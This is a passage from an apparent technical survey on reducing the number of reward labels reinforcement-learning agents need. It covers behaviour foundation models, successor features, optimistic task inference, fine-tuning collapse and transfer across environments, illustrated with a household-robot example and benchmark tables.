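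Comparisons can't fix poor coverage in the stored data. When a point had to move to the bottom right corner of a square, the method scored 6 with all 2,000 comparisons, although it scored 927 for the top left corner. The stored data rarely covered the bottom right, so the agent had little chance to learn how to get there, and the short clips contained little information about it.

### Exploring while asking

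An agent may not need a separate reward-free stage if it explores well while it asks for judgements. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no stored data and no pre-trained networks. Its agent learns a dynamics model, a reward model and an estimate of future return together, and plans actions that look rewarding or would reduce its uncertainty about any of the three. Once it has used all its comparisons, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

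Its success rate on ten robot-arm tasks, averaged over a million training steps, was 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 62% for MRN, both of which build on PEBBLE. A version that planned without regard to uncertainty scored 63%, so having a dynamics model wasn't enough. Leaving out only the uncertainty about the dynamics lowered the score to 70%, which suggests that learning how the environment works still mattered even without a separate stage for it. Choosing comparisons without regard to uncertainty and predicted reward lowered the score to 69%. Nabail and colleagues used a program as the teacher, so their results don't show whether a person could judge the clips reliably.

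## Can a pre-trained agent take up a new task from a few reward labels?

Yang, Hsu and colleagues could work with as few as 200 comparisons because their agent already had a large family of policies, and the comparisons were mostly needed to identify which one fitted the task. A model that learns such a family without reward is called a behaviour foundation model. Most research on these models uses step scores instead of comparisons. Someone labels a set of states with their rewards, and a short calculation turns the labels into a list of numbers that selects a policy. Each label is a reward query, so query efficiency depends on how many labels the calculation needs.

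### Describing a reward with a few numbers

Suppose the household robot describes each square s with two features, written φ(s). The first is 1 if the square has carpet and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the square is in sunlight and 0 otherwise. The owner scores three squares.

| Square | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shady carpet | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Sunny bare floor | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Sunny carpet | (1, 1) | 1 |

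The robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features,

r(s) = z · φ(s),

where z, the task vector, holds one weight per feature. Finding z from the labels is task inference. The usual method is least squares, which picks the z that minimises the sum of (r(s) − z · φ(s))² over the labelled states. Here z = (2, −1) fits all three labels exactly: the owner likes carpet and mildly dislikes sun. The robot can now work out the reward on every other square.

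The first two labels determine z, and the third only confirms it. In general, d features need d exact labels, provided that no labelled state's features are a weighted sum of the others'. As in Kong and Yang's theorem, the number of labels needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

### From a task vector to a policy

The robot still has to work out how to act. It can prepare for this with successor features, the expected discounted sum of the features that a policy will meet:

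ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

If the reward is z · φ(s), the policy's expected return is z · ψ(s, a), because z is the same at every step and factors out of the discounted sum. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays on one square collects ten times that square's features. Staying on a shady carpet therefore has successor features (10, 0), staying on a sunny carpet has (10, 10), and staying on a sunny bare floor has (0, 10). For z = (2, −1), the returns are 20, 10 and −10. If the owner's taste changes to z = (−1, 3), the robot can compute the new returns of −10, 20 and 30 without new experience.

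A behaviour foundation model trains a policy for every task vector z, rather than comparing a few ready-made policies. During pre-training, the algorithm draws a z, treats z · φ(s) as the reward, and trains a network ψ(s, a, z) together with a policy π_z that picks the action with the highest z · ψ(s, a, z). The algorithm computes these rewards from the features, so it needs no reward queries. When given a real task, the agent infers z from the reward labels and runs π_z. This policy is optimal if the networks are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

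The choice of practice tasks also matters. Most methods draw the task vector z uniformly from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows why this is inefficient. For a random task, the variance in return between policies is on average the total variance of their successor features divided by d, the number of dimensions. Suppose a robot's behaviours differ in only 3 of 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. A random task then gives an average variance of 3/50, or 0.06, while a task aligned with one of the three directions gives 1. Nearly all behaviours earn similar returns on most random tasks, so the policy learns little from them. Bendib and colleagues instead add up the discounted features along stretches of recorded behaviour and scale the sum to length 1 to get the task vector. This improved performance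 on new tasks by an average of 20% across several benchmarks and methods.

### Learning the features as well

A person chose carpet and sunlight as the features. An agent that doesn't know its later tasks has to learn its own features. The forward-backward method, from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), learns the features and the policies together.

It begins with the successor measure M, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state, and approximates it with a product of two networks' outputs:

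M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the data that lies at s′. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the forward output F as a summary of where the agent will go from s under the policy for z, and the backward output B as a summary of the possible routes to s′.

An action's value is the sum, over all future states, of expected visits times reward. Substituting the product for M turns this sum into F(s, a, z) · z, with

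z = average over the data of r(s) · B(s).

The agent therefore infers the task by averaging B, weighted by reward, and its policy picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. To reach a known goal state g, the agent can set z = B(g), which requires no reward labels.

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) reported the largest early test, which compared the forward-backward method with ten ways of learning features separately, on 13 tasks built on Laskin and colleagues' benchmark. Every method learned from the same stored data, collected by several exploration algorithms, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the ranking. With a good data set, the forward-backward method reached 85% of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the task's reward. Laplacian features, which come from a spectral analysis of the environment's transitions,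 also did well. Features from ICM's inverse model, contrastive learning and APS gave inconsistent results.

Not every study has reproduced this ranking of the alternatives. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), Laplacian features scored 244 on the Walker stand task, compared with 903 for the forward-backward method and 878 for the paper's own, simpler method.

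Training the forward-backward model can also be unstable, because F and B describe policies that themselves depend on F, so each update changes the training target. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* removes this loop by learning F and B only for the behaviour that produced the data, then improving on that behaviour once. In small test problems, the errors were 100,000 times smaller than with the original method. Across ten domains, average performance on new tasks rose by 24%.

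### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Researchers call all of this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent's networks need no further training when the task arrives, though the agent still needs a reward. Touati and colleagues call an agent truly zero-shot if it receives the reward as an explicit formula, and few-shot if it receives a set of labelled states.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard practice is to label about 50,000 states from the pre-training data for each task. A person who took two seconds per label would need about 28 hours, half the time needed for the fine-tuning stage of Laskin and colleagues' benchmark.

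A typical model has around 50 features, so 50 exact labels would be enough if the reward were a weighted sum of those features. Researchers usually use a thousand times as many. One reason is that a program produces the labels with almost no effort, so researchers have had little reason to use fewer. Another is probably that real rewards only roughly fit the features, so the estimated weights depend on which states are in the sample.

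Rupf and colleagues raise two further problems. The pre-training data may be proprietary or no longer available, which leaves nothing to label. When the agent sees camera images, judging success from a single image can be difficult and expensive.

### Trying out policies while the labels come in

OpTI-BFM needs no stored data. The agent acts in the environment, receives a reward at each step, and keeps updating its estimate of z. It must choose which policy to run while still unsure what the task is.

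The estimate ẑ comes from least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights:

ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ, where V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ.

The matrix V records how much the agent has seen of each direction in feature space. Around ẑ lies a confidence set, an ellipsoid that contains the true z with high probability:

C = { z : (z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ β² }.

It is narrow in directions with many observations and wide in the others, and β sets its overall size. The agent then chooses optimistically. For each candidate policy, it finds the task vector in C that would give that policy the highest return, and it runs the policy with the highest such return. This amounts to maximising

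ẑ · ψ(s, z) + β √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) ),

the estimated return plus a bonus for uncertainty. In practice the agent scores 128 candidates drawn from the confidence set at every step.

Suppose the household robot has spent nine steps on a shady carpet and received a reward of 2 each time. With λ and β both 1, its estimate is ẑ = (1.8, 0). The first weight is slightly below 2 because of the penalty, and the second is 0 because the robot has no data on sunlight yet. The table gives the scores for staying on each kind of square, ignoring travel time.

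| Policy | Estimate + bonus after nine steps | After two more steps, on a sunny carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on shady carpet | 18.0 + 3.2 = 21.2 | 17.5 + 3.1 = 20.6 |
| Stay on sunny carpet | 18.0 + 10.5 = 28.5 | 12.5 + 5.9 = 18.4 |
| Stay on sunny bare floor | 0.0 + 10.0 = 10.0 | −5.0 + 6.1 = 1.1 |

The robot first tries the sunny carpet, because sunlight might be worth a lot. After two rewards of 1 there, it goes back to the shady carpet, because even an optimistic guess about sunlight no longer makes the sunny carpet look better. It never tries the sunny bare floor. Its estimate of the second weight is still −0.5 instead of −1, but a more accurate estimate wouldn't change what it does. IDRL, described in an earlier section, saves queries in the same way.

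### The guarantee and its assumptions

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total regret over n episodes is at most of the order of d√n, leaving out logarithms. Regret here is the return lost compared with running the policy for the true z from the start. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks as d/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof requires four conditions:

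- The successor features are exact, and each π_z is optimal for its own z.
- The reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise that averages to zero.
- The agent finds the exact maximum when it chooses a policy.
- The features and the true task vector have limited length.

It also covers only a version that picks a new z at the start of each episode. The experiments used a version that picks a new z at every step, which worked better but has no guarantee.

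The first two conditions never hold exactly in practice. If the features can describe the reward only to within an error ζ, the bound gains a term proportional to ζnd. This term grows linearly with the number of episodes, so the average regret may never fall to zero. Errors in the successor features add a term that grows even faster.

### Five episodes instead of 50,000 labels

Rupf and colleagues pre-trained forward-backward models on 10 million transitions that an RND agent had collected without reward. They used four tasks each for Walker, Quadruped and the two-legged runner Cheetah. For reference, they also ran the policy that standard task inference selects from 50,000 reward labels.

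OpTI-BFM matched this reference on all the tasks within 5 episodes, or 5,000 rewarded steps. That is a tenth of the usual number of labels and a twentieth of the benchmark's fine-tuning budget. At the prices in the earlier ledger, the labels cost $250 per task instead of $2,500. The 10 million reward-free steps cost another $100, shared across all tasks for the same body.

Part of the saving comes from using the link between features and rewards. LoLA, an older method that ignores this link and searches for a good z by trial and error, improved more slowly from the same starting point. The agent's choice of what to observe also mattered. When the researchers fitted z in the same way to the first n labelled steps from each source, steps from OpTI-BFM tended to give better policies than steps from RND, and both did better than steps from randomly chosen policies.

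In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to find and stay in the only cell of a maze that gave a reward. It explored the whole maze before settling in that cell, and came close to the reference within a few episodes. When the researchers added noise ten times as large as the largest reward, the robot learned much more slowly.

These results have some limitations. A program supplied every label, and the reference is only as good as standard task inference, which can pick a poor policy. The researchers also chose β separately for each environment by comparing returns, which used reward information not included in the label count, though they tried only three values and found that the choice made little difference.

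### Choosing when to ask

OpTI-BFM as described receives a label at every step, including steps that add almost nothing to its knowledge. Rupf and colleagues also tested a variant that requests a label only if

log(1 + φ(s)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(s)) ≥ κ.

The left side measures how much the label would shrink the confidence set, and κ is a threshold. After nine labelled steps on shady carpet, a tenth step there has a value of 0.10, while a first step on sunny carpet has a value of 0.74. With κ at 0.5, the robot would ask for a label only on the sunny carpet. The rule doesn't depend on the labels themselves, so the agent can apply it before anyone judges the step.

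The rule also limits the total number of queries. Each label increases the logarithm of V's determinant by at least κ, and an inequality from the regret proof bounds that logarithm from above. With 50 features of length at most 1, λ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the agent can make at most 125 queries, however long it acts. Whether 125 labels are enough for a good policy depends on how well the features fit the reward.

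This variant matched the main method's performance with about a tenth of the labels, though mainly on the easier tasks. If the same reduction applied to the 5,000 labels above, a person could give the remaining 500 in about 17 minutes. A higher threshold saves more labels but takes more episodes, because the agent has to explore further to find states worth querying. This is worthwhile if steps are much easier to obtain than labels.

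### An independent test on a small grid

In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) developed almost the same rule for rewards that nobody can compute in advance, such as a user's reactions or electricity prices. They tested it on a nine-by-nine grid with nine features, noisy rewards and ten random tasks. The agent could run the best policy after about 100 to 150 rewarded steps.

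Labelling each of the 81 squares once would have taken fewer queries, so this is not a saving in such a small environment. The number also partly reflects a hand-tuned setting. The researchers kept the exploration bonus high for 50 steps and then reduced it to zero by step 150, so the agent had to settle on a policy at about that time. They also drew every task from the span of the features (the set of all their weighted sums), so the test never included a reward that the features couldn't describe.

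One set of features in the grid experiment recorded only which of nine regions the agent was in. With these features, the agent visited all the regions efficiently but had no reason to enter their far corners. Bagot and colleagues regard this as both a limitation and a benefit. Exploring differences that the model can't represent would be wasted effort, since no policy in the family could respond to them. But if the reward depends on such a difference, the agent won't discover that.

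### Rewards that the features can't describe

The owner in the original example wants the robot on one particular square. With only carpet and sunlight as features, no z can describe that reward unless no other square has the same features. Least squares will still return a z, but a robot acting on it will pursue the closest reward that its features can describe.

More labels can't fix this. Suppose the three squares at the start of this section had rewards of 2, −1 and 4, because the owner especially likes carpet and sun together. The best fit is z = (3, 0), which predicts 3, 0 and 3. The robot then has no preference between the two carpeted squares, although one is worth twice as much as the other. Labelling the same squares a thousand more times would give the same fit.

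Forward-backward models have this limit too. Touati and colleagues point out that with d numbers per state, the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that an exact model needs at least one number for each state-action pair. That would be 125 for the household robot and infinitely many for a body with continuous joint angles. With fewer, the model's predicted values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards, though these may not be rewards anyone would want the agent to pursue.

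Rupf and colleagues tested how much this matters for task inference by exaggerating the part of Cheetah's rewards that the features couldn't describe. On some tasks, OpTI-BFM's performance then fell slightly more than that of the 50,000-label reference, probably because OpTI-BFM uses the features both to decide where to collect labels and to interpret them.

Using more features can lower the success rate when the number of reward labels is fixed. On a maze task in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), least squares led to a success rate of 74.3% with 50 features, 25.3% with 200 and 9.2% with 500. A larger model can in principle describe more rewards, but it may not have learned useful features, and least squares may not find the right z.

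### When the best fit picks the wrong policy

Tu and colleagues mainly argue that least squares optimizes the wrong objective. It makes the predicted rewards as accurate as possible on average, but the agent needs a z whose policy goes to the right places. To see the difference, suppose the household robot's owner labels all 25 squares of the floor, only one of which is a sunny carpet.

| Square | Number of squares | True reward | Predicted by z = (2.25, −0.75) | Predicted by z = (2, 0.1) |
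|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shady carpet | 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Sunny bare floor | 10 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.1 |
| Sunny carpet | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Shady bare floor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | | 7.5 | 15.7 |

The first task vector, the least-squares solution, fits the common squares well but predicts far too little reward for the best square, so the robot settles on a shady carpet and gets a reward of 2 per step. The second vector has twice the error but leads the robot to the sunny carpet, where it gets 4 per step.

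A bound in the paper explains how this can happen. The return lost by acting on a predicted reward is at most

(largest error in the predicted reward) × (total difference in discounted visits),

where the second factor compares the resulting policy's visits with the best policy's. The loss is zero if the rewards are exact, but also if the visits are the same. In the example, at γ = 0.9 and ignoring travel, the least-squares policy spends ten discounted steps on the wrong square instead of the right one. The visits differ by 20 in total and the largest reward error is 2.5, so the bound is 50, while the actual loss is 20. With the second task vector, the visits don't differ and the loss is zero, even though one prediction is off by 1.9.

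The states that the best policy will visit aren't known in advance, so Tu and colleagues use high-reward states as a substitute. They observe that good policies mostly visit such states, which they present as an empirical pattern, not a theorem. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares solution for z and divides the labelled states into a high-reward group and the rest. It then adjusts z to raise the lowest predictions in the first group and lower the highest predictions in the second, with a penalty for moving too far from the least-squares predictions. The adjustment takes about a second.

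They tested BLS on five kinds of pre-trained model in OGBench, a set of maze and object-handling tasks with sparse rewards. The table gives average success rates when the agent observes coordinates instead of images.

| Model | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

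The gains hold on average but not on every task. In one large maze, BLS lowered the forward-backward model's success rate from 51.5% to 45.7%. Better inference also can't produce a behaviour the model never learned. When a robot arm had to move two cubes, the forward-backward model succeeded about 2% of the time with least squares and 3% with BLS.

On 20 movement tasks with denser rewards, BLS raised the average return from 563 to 619. Much of the gain came from tasks in which a point had to follow certain paths or reach certain corners, while the Walker scores hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if least squares does worst when valuable states are rare.

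Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, found the same weakness in forward-backward inference. When they placed a model's states on a ring, with most of the data near the inner edge, the inferred rewards blurred where data was scarce. Their method, ZOL, estimates how often each candidate policy would visit the stored states and gives those states more weight. It raised the average return on 16 movement tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and the success rate on OGBench from 45% to 47%. In Tu and colleagues' own OGBench runs, however, ZOL averaged 40.2%, no better than least squares at 40.8%.

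BLS and ZOL make better use of labels but weren't designed to need fewer. Tu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states per task on OGBench and the movement tasks, and 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. BLS also requires knowing which states have high rewards, and the best weight for its penalty depends on whether the reward is sparse or dense. If high-reward states are rare, a few hundred labels might not include any. Optimistic exploration could help find such states, but neither Rupf and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues combined the two approaches.

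For some tasks, an agent can use an example of the goal instead of scores. Tu and colleagues gave the humanoid 50 target poses to reach. It succeeded 14% of the time when they scored thousands of stored states by their closeness to the target and applied least squares. It succeeded 50% of the time when they gave the model the target pose and set z = B(g), and BLS raised this only to 52%. Using an example works only when the task is to reach a state that someone can show to the agent.

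## When are the gains lost in further training or in a new environment?

The agents in the last section mostly kept their networks fixed and used reward labels to choose among policies they already had. If none of those policies is good enough, the agent has to fine-tune its networks on the task's reward. Performance often drops sharply when fine-tuning starts, and some agents never recover. An agent can also lose its advantage without further training if it has to act in a different environment from the one it explored.

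### Why performance drops when the reward arrives

Most of these agents have a policy network and a value network, which estimates the return that will follow each action. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, so bad estimates soon lead to bad behaviour.

After reward-free pre-training, the value estimates predict the intrinsic reward instead of the task's reward. If the household robot was trained on a reward for novelty, its value network gives high values to rarely visited corners, even if going there doesn't help with the owner's task. The task's reward may also be on a different scale. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of r per step has a discounted return of 100r. If the intrinsic reward averages 0.1 per step and the task's reward averages 1, typical values have to rise from 10 to 100, but they rise at different times. The estimate for an action that the robot happens to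 try early goes up, while the estimates for better actions that it hasn't tried yet stay near 10, so the policy shifts away from them.

Performance can drop even when the reward stays the same, if the agent stops training on its old data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied agents whose pre-training had already used the task's reward. Without the old data, two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly 0% success on a simulated kitchen task and didn't recover. A third, Cal-QL, designed for fine-tuning, recovered but struggled to get beyond its starting level. All three worked when they kept training on the old data.

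The collapse starts with how a value network learns, which is by moving its estimate for an action towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next action. Algorithms that learn from stored data often give low estimates to actions missing from the data, to discourage the policy from choosing them. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward is 1 at every step, and the network correctly values an action at 10. If the next action during fine-tuning is an unfamiliar one with an estimate of 2, the network moves its correct estimate of 10 towards 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8. The reduced estimate then lowers the estimate for the step before, and so on backwards.

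As Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of old data in training from 25% to zero, the estimates for the old data became increasingly inaccurate. The error on new data stayed small, so anyone who monitored only that error would have missed the problem.

### Softening the drop

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to let the pre-trained policy act for 5,000 steps before any network changes. The agent then trains on this experience with an algorithm that lacks the built-in pessimism. The experience resembles both the old data and what the agent will meet next. Performance still dips at first but recovers quickly. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg, success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. An agent that learned from scratch, with the old data in its memory, succeeded in 0 out of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. The warm-up uses reward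 queries, since the agent trains on the rewards from those 5,000 steps.

Other remedies restrain the policy or prepare the value network. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier system, Video PreTraining, that penalised the policy for moving away from its pre-trained version. Without the penalty, training collapsed after some initial progress. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an additional value network before fine-tuning begins. According to *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent tends to be most stable if it keeps both its old data and an algorithm that penalises unfamiliar actions. But Zhou and colleagues found that this combination slows later improvement, so it suits an agent that needs only small adjustments better than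 one with a lot left to learn.

None of this deals with a change of reward. Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pre-trained a family of skills on stored data without reward, chose the skill that best fitted the task, and fine-tuned it. To put the intrinsic reward from pre-training and the task's reward on the same scale, they subtracted the average from each and divided by its standard deviation. On running tasks with a reward at every step, this normalization prevented the early drop in performance and substantially improved final performance.

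They left this step out on tasks with sparse rewards, and their method still did well. The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning. Unlike the new method, IQL and Cal-QL used the task's reward in pre-training.

| Task and data set | IQL | Cal-QL | Reward-free pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, "diverse" | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 | 22 → 54 |
| Largest maze, "play" | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 | 17 → 58 |
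| Large maze, "diverse" | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 11 → 95 |
| Large maze, "play" | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 14 → 88 |
| Kitchen, "partial" | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | 48 → 75 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 48 → 74 |

The IQL column is the closest comparison, because Kim and colleagues built their own method on IQL for these tasks. Surprisingly, the agent does better when it hasn't seen the reward during pre-training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to richer features, since a network that has to serve many skills can't treat most situations alike. They also found that reusing the value network mattered more than reusing the policy, even though the value network's estimates were for a different reward. They expect less benefit when the stored data are narrow and already tailored to the task.

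The method saves fewer queries than it seems to. On the movement tasks, choosing the skill required labels for only about 0.2% of the stored data, but the fine-tuning algorithm also uses old transitions and their task rewards, and each of those rewards is a label.

### Searching among policies instead of retraining them

Fine-tuning a behaviour foundation model can keep its networks fixed and adjust only the task vector z. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) point out that z has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions of parameters. Their two methods, ReLA and LoLA, start from the z given by standard task inference and improve it.

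ReLA corrects for the part of the reward that the features can't describe. In the earlier example, the owner gave rewards of 2 for shady carpet, −1 for sunny bare floor and 4 for sunny carpet, and the best fit predicted 3, 0 and 3. Subtracting the predictions from the rewards leaves −1, −1 and 1. ReLA keeps the pre-trained value estimates frozen and trains a small extra network on the long-run value of these leftovers. At γ = 0.9, this network would learn to add 10 for staying on the sunny carpet and subtract 10 for staying on the shady one. Their total values become 40 and 20 instead of 30 each, so the robot can look for a z whose policy goes to the sunny carpet.

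LoLA, the alternative to OpTI-BFM mentioned in the last section, does not use the extra network. It samples several task vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each from the same starting state, and moves the current vector towards those that produced more reward.

Sikchi and colleagues tested LoLA and ReLA on four kinds of pre-trained model and 64 tasks. Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved on standard task inference by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on a humanoid. Retraining the whole policy caused much larger early drops in performance, even with Zhou and colleagues' warm-up, and on the humanoid it erased the pre-trained behaviour within a few steps. ReLA's performance also dropped on some tasks, apparently because of the usual difficulty of training its extra network on new experience. Only LoLA improved steadily everywhere, but it has to reset the environment to states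 the agent visited earlier, which usually requires a simulator.

### Keeping the data and guessing their rewards

An agent can also discard its pre-trained networks and keep the experience. The stored transitions show where actions lead but carry no rewards, and labelling them all would use up the queries that pre-training was meant to save. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, have the agent fill in the missing rewards itself, with optimistic guesses. The label for a stored state and action is

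r̂(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + (1/L) · ‖f(s, a) − g(s, a)‖²,

where r_θ is a reward model fitted to the rewards seen so far in the task. The second term is the RND bonus, with f as the trained network, g as the fixed one and L as the number of their outputs. It is large for anything the agent hasn't yet tried since the task began.

Suppose the household robot's overnight data include a trip to the far corner. In the morning, it has not yet seen any rewards there, so the bonus raises the corner's estimated value, and the robot follows the stored route directly there. If it receives a reward of zero, the corner's label falls and another unvisited region becomes the most attractive. An ordinary novelty bonus applies only to places the robot has reached since the task began, so it pushes the robot gradually outwards from where it has already been.

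Agents can exploit a reward model that overrates some behaviour, as an earlier section described. Here the overrating is deliberate, and it does little lasting harm because the agent visits the overrated places and sees their true reward.

In simulated mazes and hand-manipulation tasks, the method nearly matched an agent that had the true rewards for all the old data. Without the bonus, agents did poorly in the mazes. The method fell further behind the agent with true rewards when robot arms learned from images, though starting from an encoder pre-trained on the same data narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues also removed some of the old data for one maze. With a random 1% of the transitions left, the method still came close to the agent with true rewards. When they removed everything near the goal, it never succeeded until they added a novelty bonus for new experience as well.

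*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses unlabelled data only to train an encoder, then fine-tunes on Atari games for 100,000 steps (about two hours of play). Its best agent, which used a larger model and data closer to the tasks, approached human-level scores.

### One data set for several rewards

The simplest kind of transfer keeps the environment and changes only the reward. Stored experience should suit this well, since recorded transitions remain accurate when the reward changes. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a procedure called ExORL. An agent explores for a million steps without reward. A program then labels every transition with a task's reward, and a new agent learns from the labelled data without acting in the environment. For another task, only the labelling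 and learning need repeating.

Agents trained on one reward-free data set for the two-legged Walker almost solved standing and walking and made good progress on running. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, reward-free data led to scores 106% higher than data from an agent trained on the standing reward. The standing agent's data were good for learning to stand but contained little else. A mixture with only 25% reward-free data did nearly as well on new tasks as reward-free data alone, so someone who already has task-specific data may need to add only a modest amount of reward-free data.

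More exploration generally helped, from 100,000 steps up to 10 million. But in the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, longer pre-training often failed to improve the fine-tuned policy or made it worse. The data probably kept getting more useful while the policy that collected them became a worse starting point. The evidence for steady gains comes from two tasks on one body, though.

Exploration sometimes collected the wrong data. On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which drove the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. On the Cheetah running task, no data set led to a policy close to the best.

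ExORL also uses a million reward labels per task, as many as an ordinary training run of the same length. Its experiment shows that data collected without rewards can serve several tasks, but using fewer reward queries requires a way to label only part of the data, such as the query rules of Kong and Yang or the optimistic guesses of Li and colleagues.

### A new environment

A change of environment is harder, because it makes some of the stored knowledge false. Suppose the household robot has explored two floors. On the first, turning right leads to shady carpet and turning left to a sunny bare floor, and on the second the two are swapped. At γ = 0.9, the successor features for turning right are (10, 0) on the first floor and (0, 10) on the second. A model that can't tell the floors apart learns the average, (5, 5), for both turns. For an owner with z = (2, −1), it estimates that each turn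 is worth 5, although on each floor one turn is worth 20 and the other −10.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour foundation models with meta-reinforcement learning. A meta-learning agent trains on many combinations of environment and reward, so that its policy learns to identify the current combination from the first few episodes. The comparison used a nine-by-nine grid in which every cell had its own reward. The researchers could shuffle the cells into about 6 × 10¹²⁰ layouts. The agents had six episodes to find the best cell and stay there.

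The meta-learning agent did well on new combinations of layout and reward only after training on many of each. When it trained on few rewards, it didn't learn to follow new ones. The behaviour foundation model needed no training rewards and could adapt to new ones as long as the layout stayed the same, but it failed when its training data came from more than one layout.

Grigsby and colleagues' first fix is to give the model information about its current environment. A separate network condenses the agent's recent steps into a short summary, which the model treats as part of the state. The network learns by predicting the next step's representation and the action that led there, so it needs no rewards. The researchers tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. In normal conditions, a model trained without these variations had a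 tracking error of 117. Training across all the conditions raised the error to 133, and adding the summary lowered it to 122, recovering about 70% of the loss. In conditions outside the training range, the summary reduced the error only slightly, from 152 to 146.

The full method, MetaBFM, combines the two approaches in one policy. The policy learns to maximise

(1 − α) · Q_SF + α · Q_R,

where Q_SF is the value of an action for the task vector z. Q_R is the value for a second reward, made up of β parts real training reward and 1 − β parts intrinsic reward for exploring. The policy trains with many values of α and β, and the user sets them afterwards.

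| α | β | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Follows the task vector inferred from reward labels |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 1 | 1 | Acts like a meta-learning agent |

In one test of MetaBFM, the agent had to reach a hidden goal in an unknown wind, and no training goal lay in the upper left quarter of the area. With α and β set to 1, MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-learning on goals in the other three quarters. It did far better than meta-learning on goals in the upper left quarter once the researchers switched it to following the task vector. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on only three at a time.

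Another test used 10,000 variants of Walker's body but only one training reward, for walking. Meta-learning failed when the new task was walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM learned all three by following the task vector, but in that mode it was noticeably worse at ordinary walking. Someone therefore has to choose the mode by judging whether a task is close enough to the training rewards, and trying both would use more queries.

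On a harder set of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM matched meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on all five held-out tasks in both modes. It could adapt to a simple new reward for moving to a hidden target, even in the held-out environments, so the held-out tasks seem to have required skills that training hadn't produced.

### When only some environments have a reward

Sometimes the task stays the same, but the reward can be measured only in certain environments, such as a laboratory with sensors. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) let an agent train with reward in a few environments and then practise without it in a wider range. A reward model fitted to the labelled experience, the obvious way to supply the missing rewards, may be wrong in environments unlike those it was trained on.

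The S3G method treats the agent's episodes from the rewarded environments as examples of good behaviour. It trains a new reward model to give these episodes higher reward than the agent's current behaviour in other environments, trains the policy on that model, and repeats. If the policy finds a behaviour to which the model gives too much reward, the next update to the model lowers that reward. This correction needs no reward queries, but it relies on good behaviour looking similar in both sets of environments.

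The table gives success rates over a range of conditions wider than those with reward.

| Task | Trained only where reward exists | Fitted reward model | S3G | True reward in the wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Cheetah jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

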